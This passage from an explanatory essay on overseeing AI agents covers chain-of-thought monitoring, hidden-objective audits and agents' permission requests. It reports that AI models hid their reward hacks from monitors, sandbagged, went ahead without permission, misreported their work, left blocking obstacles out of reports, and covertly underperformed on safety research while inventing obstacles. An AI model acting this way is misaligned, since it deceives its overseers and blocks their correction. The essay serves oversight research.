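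If a batch of work started with 100 hacks, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, the shares would give roughly these numbers.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
| Hacks the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 | Up about fourfold |

The model was cheating more, but an overseer who counted the hacks it wrote about would have seen a modest improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a large one.

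Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. However, the evidence is only one pair of runs with a small model or a small amount of training, and production runs may differ.

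The incident shows one way written reasoning is a poor substitute for an explicit calculation. If a user of Karnofsky's tool rejected a plan and changed the utility function, the code that displayed the plan would stay the same, so the next display would be as accurate as the last. In a trained network, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the action. An attempt to correct the action based on the reasoning can change the reasoning instead, which leaves the overseer with less information than before.

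Developers can avoid some of this by reading the reasoning without training on it. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and it has urged other companies to preserve readable reasoning too. It considers reading chains of thought one of its most effective ways to monitor its agents. OpenAI also monitors the full record of what Astra does when used inside the company, including Astra's chains of thought.

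The drawback of that policy is that an overseer who finds a problem in the reasoning may be unable to train directly against it. Korbak and colleagues did not want developers to promise never to train on reasoning, because they thought it plausible that rewarding safer reasoning could improve a model's behavior enough to outweigh the loss in monitoring. Mowshowitz adds that chains of thought are getting harder to monitor even at companies that follow the policy, possibly because of indirect pressure from other parts of training.

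### Looking for hidden objectives inside a network

Readings of a network's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. If they were good enough, they could provide the honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted for the SmartVault.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a blind test of how well auditors could find a hidden objective. They trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly, even where the ratings are mistaken. The model first learned about these mistakes from invented documents. One supposed mistake was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model would add chocolate to dishes where it made no sense. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

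Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers down into features that people can often label. It is hard to tell how much the internal readings contributed, because the training data contained documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. There would be no such documents for a goal that a network picked up by accident. Still, the result shows that people can sometimes discover a learned goal they haven't been told about, and that outsiders who can only talk to a model are at a serious disadvantage.

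Auditors had less success in a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. The auditors could not reliably identify these models from either their answers or internal readings. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the models that were holding back. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as a sign of deception would have wrongly accused some of them.

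*Would this change your answer?* reports that interpretability tools also gave no advantage in explaining models' ordinary behavior. The researchers repeated this part of the study on Qwen3-8B while it was reasoning in writing, and the tools didn't help there either. Qwen3-8B is one small model, and better tools may do better, but an overseer would most want a second source to check the reasoning against when a model reasons in writing.

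Companies use internal readings in a narrower way. Google runs probes as a safeguard while Gemini 4 is working, along with classifiers and monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has been investigating internal monitoring as an alternative to relying only on Astra's written reasoning. A probe can warn that a model's activity resembles something the probe was trained to recognize. It doesn't list the options the model is considering or the outcome the model expects from each, and its readings may change when the model plays a different character, as they did with Gemma.

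An audit shows a model's general tendencies. The teams in Marks and colleagues' test had three days to work out their model's objective. That may be reasonable before a release, but it is far too slow for an overseer waiting to approve a command. Knowing that a model tends to please reward models also doesn't show whether its next command is an attempt to do so.

### What agents ask and what they leave out

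For most people, the closest thing to the 2010s overseer's display is the message an agent sends when it stops to ask. Developers now write instructions about when an agent should do this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's suggested prompts, which tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop and ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, if something blocks it, or if the user has to make a decision. It should also check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. An optional tool lets it ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer.

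This resembles Arbital's proposal to flag unfamiliar steps, but GPT-6.2 Astra has no separate measure of what is unfamiliar. It has to judge for itself whether a step is irreversible or the scope has changed, and if it misses either, the user never sees a question.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's tests had found that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission, and that it failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI had been trying to make the model more persistent, because earlier versions tended to give up when a task got hard. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorized limits. An agent has to work past some obstacles to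 be useful, but if it never treats one as a reason to stop, it will sometimes do things nobody approved.

When agents ask for permission, people seldom refuse. Most testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved a dangerous command even though they could see its exact text. Requests that leave something out are even harder to judge.

OpenAI found such omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reported this finding in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Mowshowitz quotes it from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially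 reduce the omissions.

Since an instruction helps so much, the models seem able to recognize the obstacles and report them. Developers who use the models without such instructions may get less complete reports, and the omissions can affect later approvals. Suppose the car-painting agent can't open the file with the approved shade of pink, picks a shade itself and reports only that the paint is ready. When it asks for permission to start spraying, its owner will assume the paint is the shade they chose.

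GPT-6 Astra had shown nearly the reverse problem a little earlier. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when the task was described as making models more capable. OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, adds that most of the chains of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform and that the company's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

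Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, noted that there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought the model might find the tasks questionable and avoid refusing them openly. The chains of thought sometimes included a brief ethical doubt, which fits his explanation. An overseer would not have found the problem from either the report or the reasoning, and that matters more than the motive. The researchers found it by comparing the model's performance under two descriptions of the same work, which nobody can do for every request.

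A request for approval today can contain the exact command that an agent proposes to run. The command is about as trustworthy as the printout of an explicit calculation, because the same program can show it and run it. However, a short command may start a long script. The request can also include the agent's description of its purpose, the results it expects, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. Developers can attach the chain of thought, or a warning from a classifier or probe.

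The agent's description can't list every option the agent considered, with the predicted outcomes and scores that decided between them. Nobody knows how to extract such a list from a language model, and the model may not contain one. No one can guarantee that the description includes everything relevant the agent has come across, either.

If the agent asks to order the paint that corrodes brake lines, its owner can be sure which paint it will order. But to learn about the corrosion, the owner may have to ask the agent directly, search the log of pages it has read, or look up the paint themselves.
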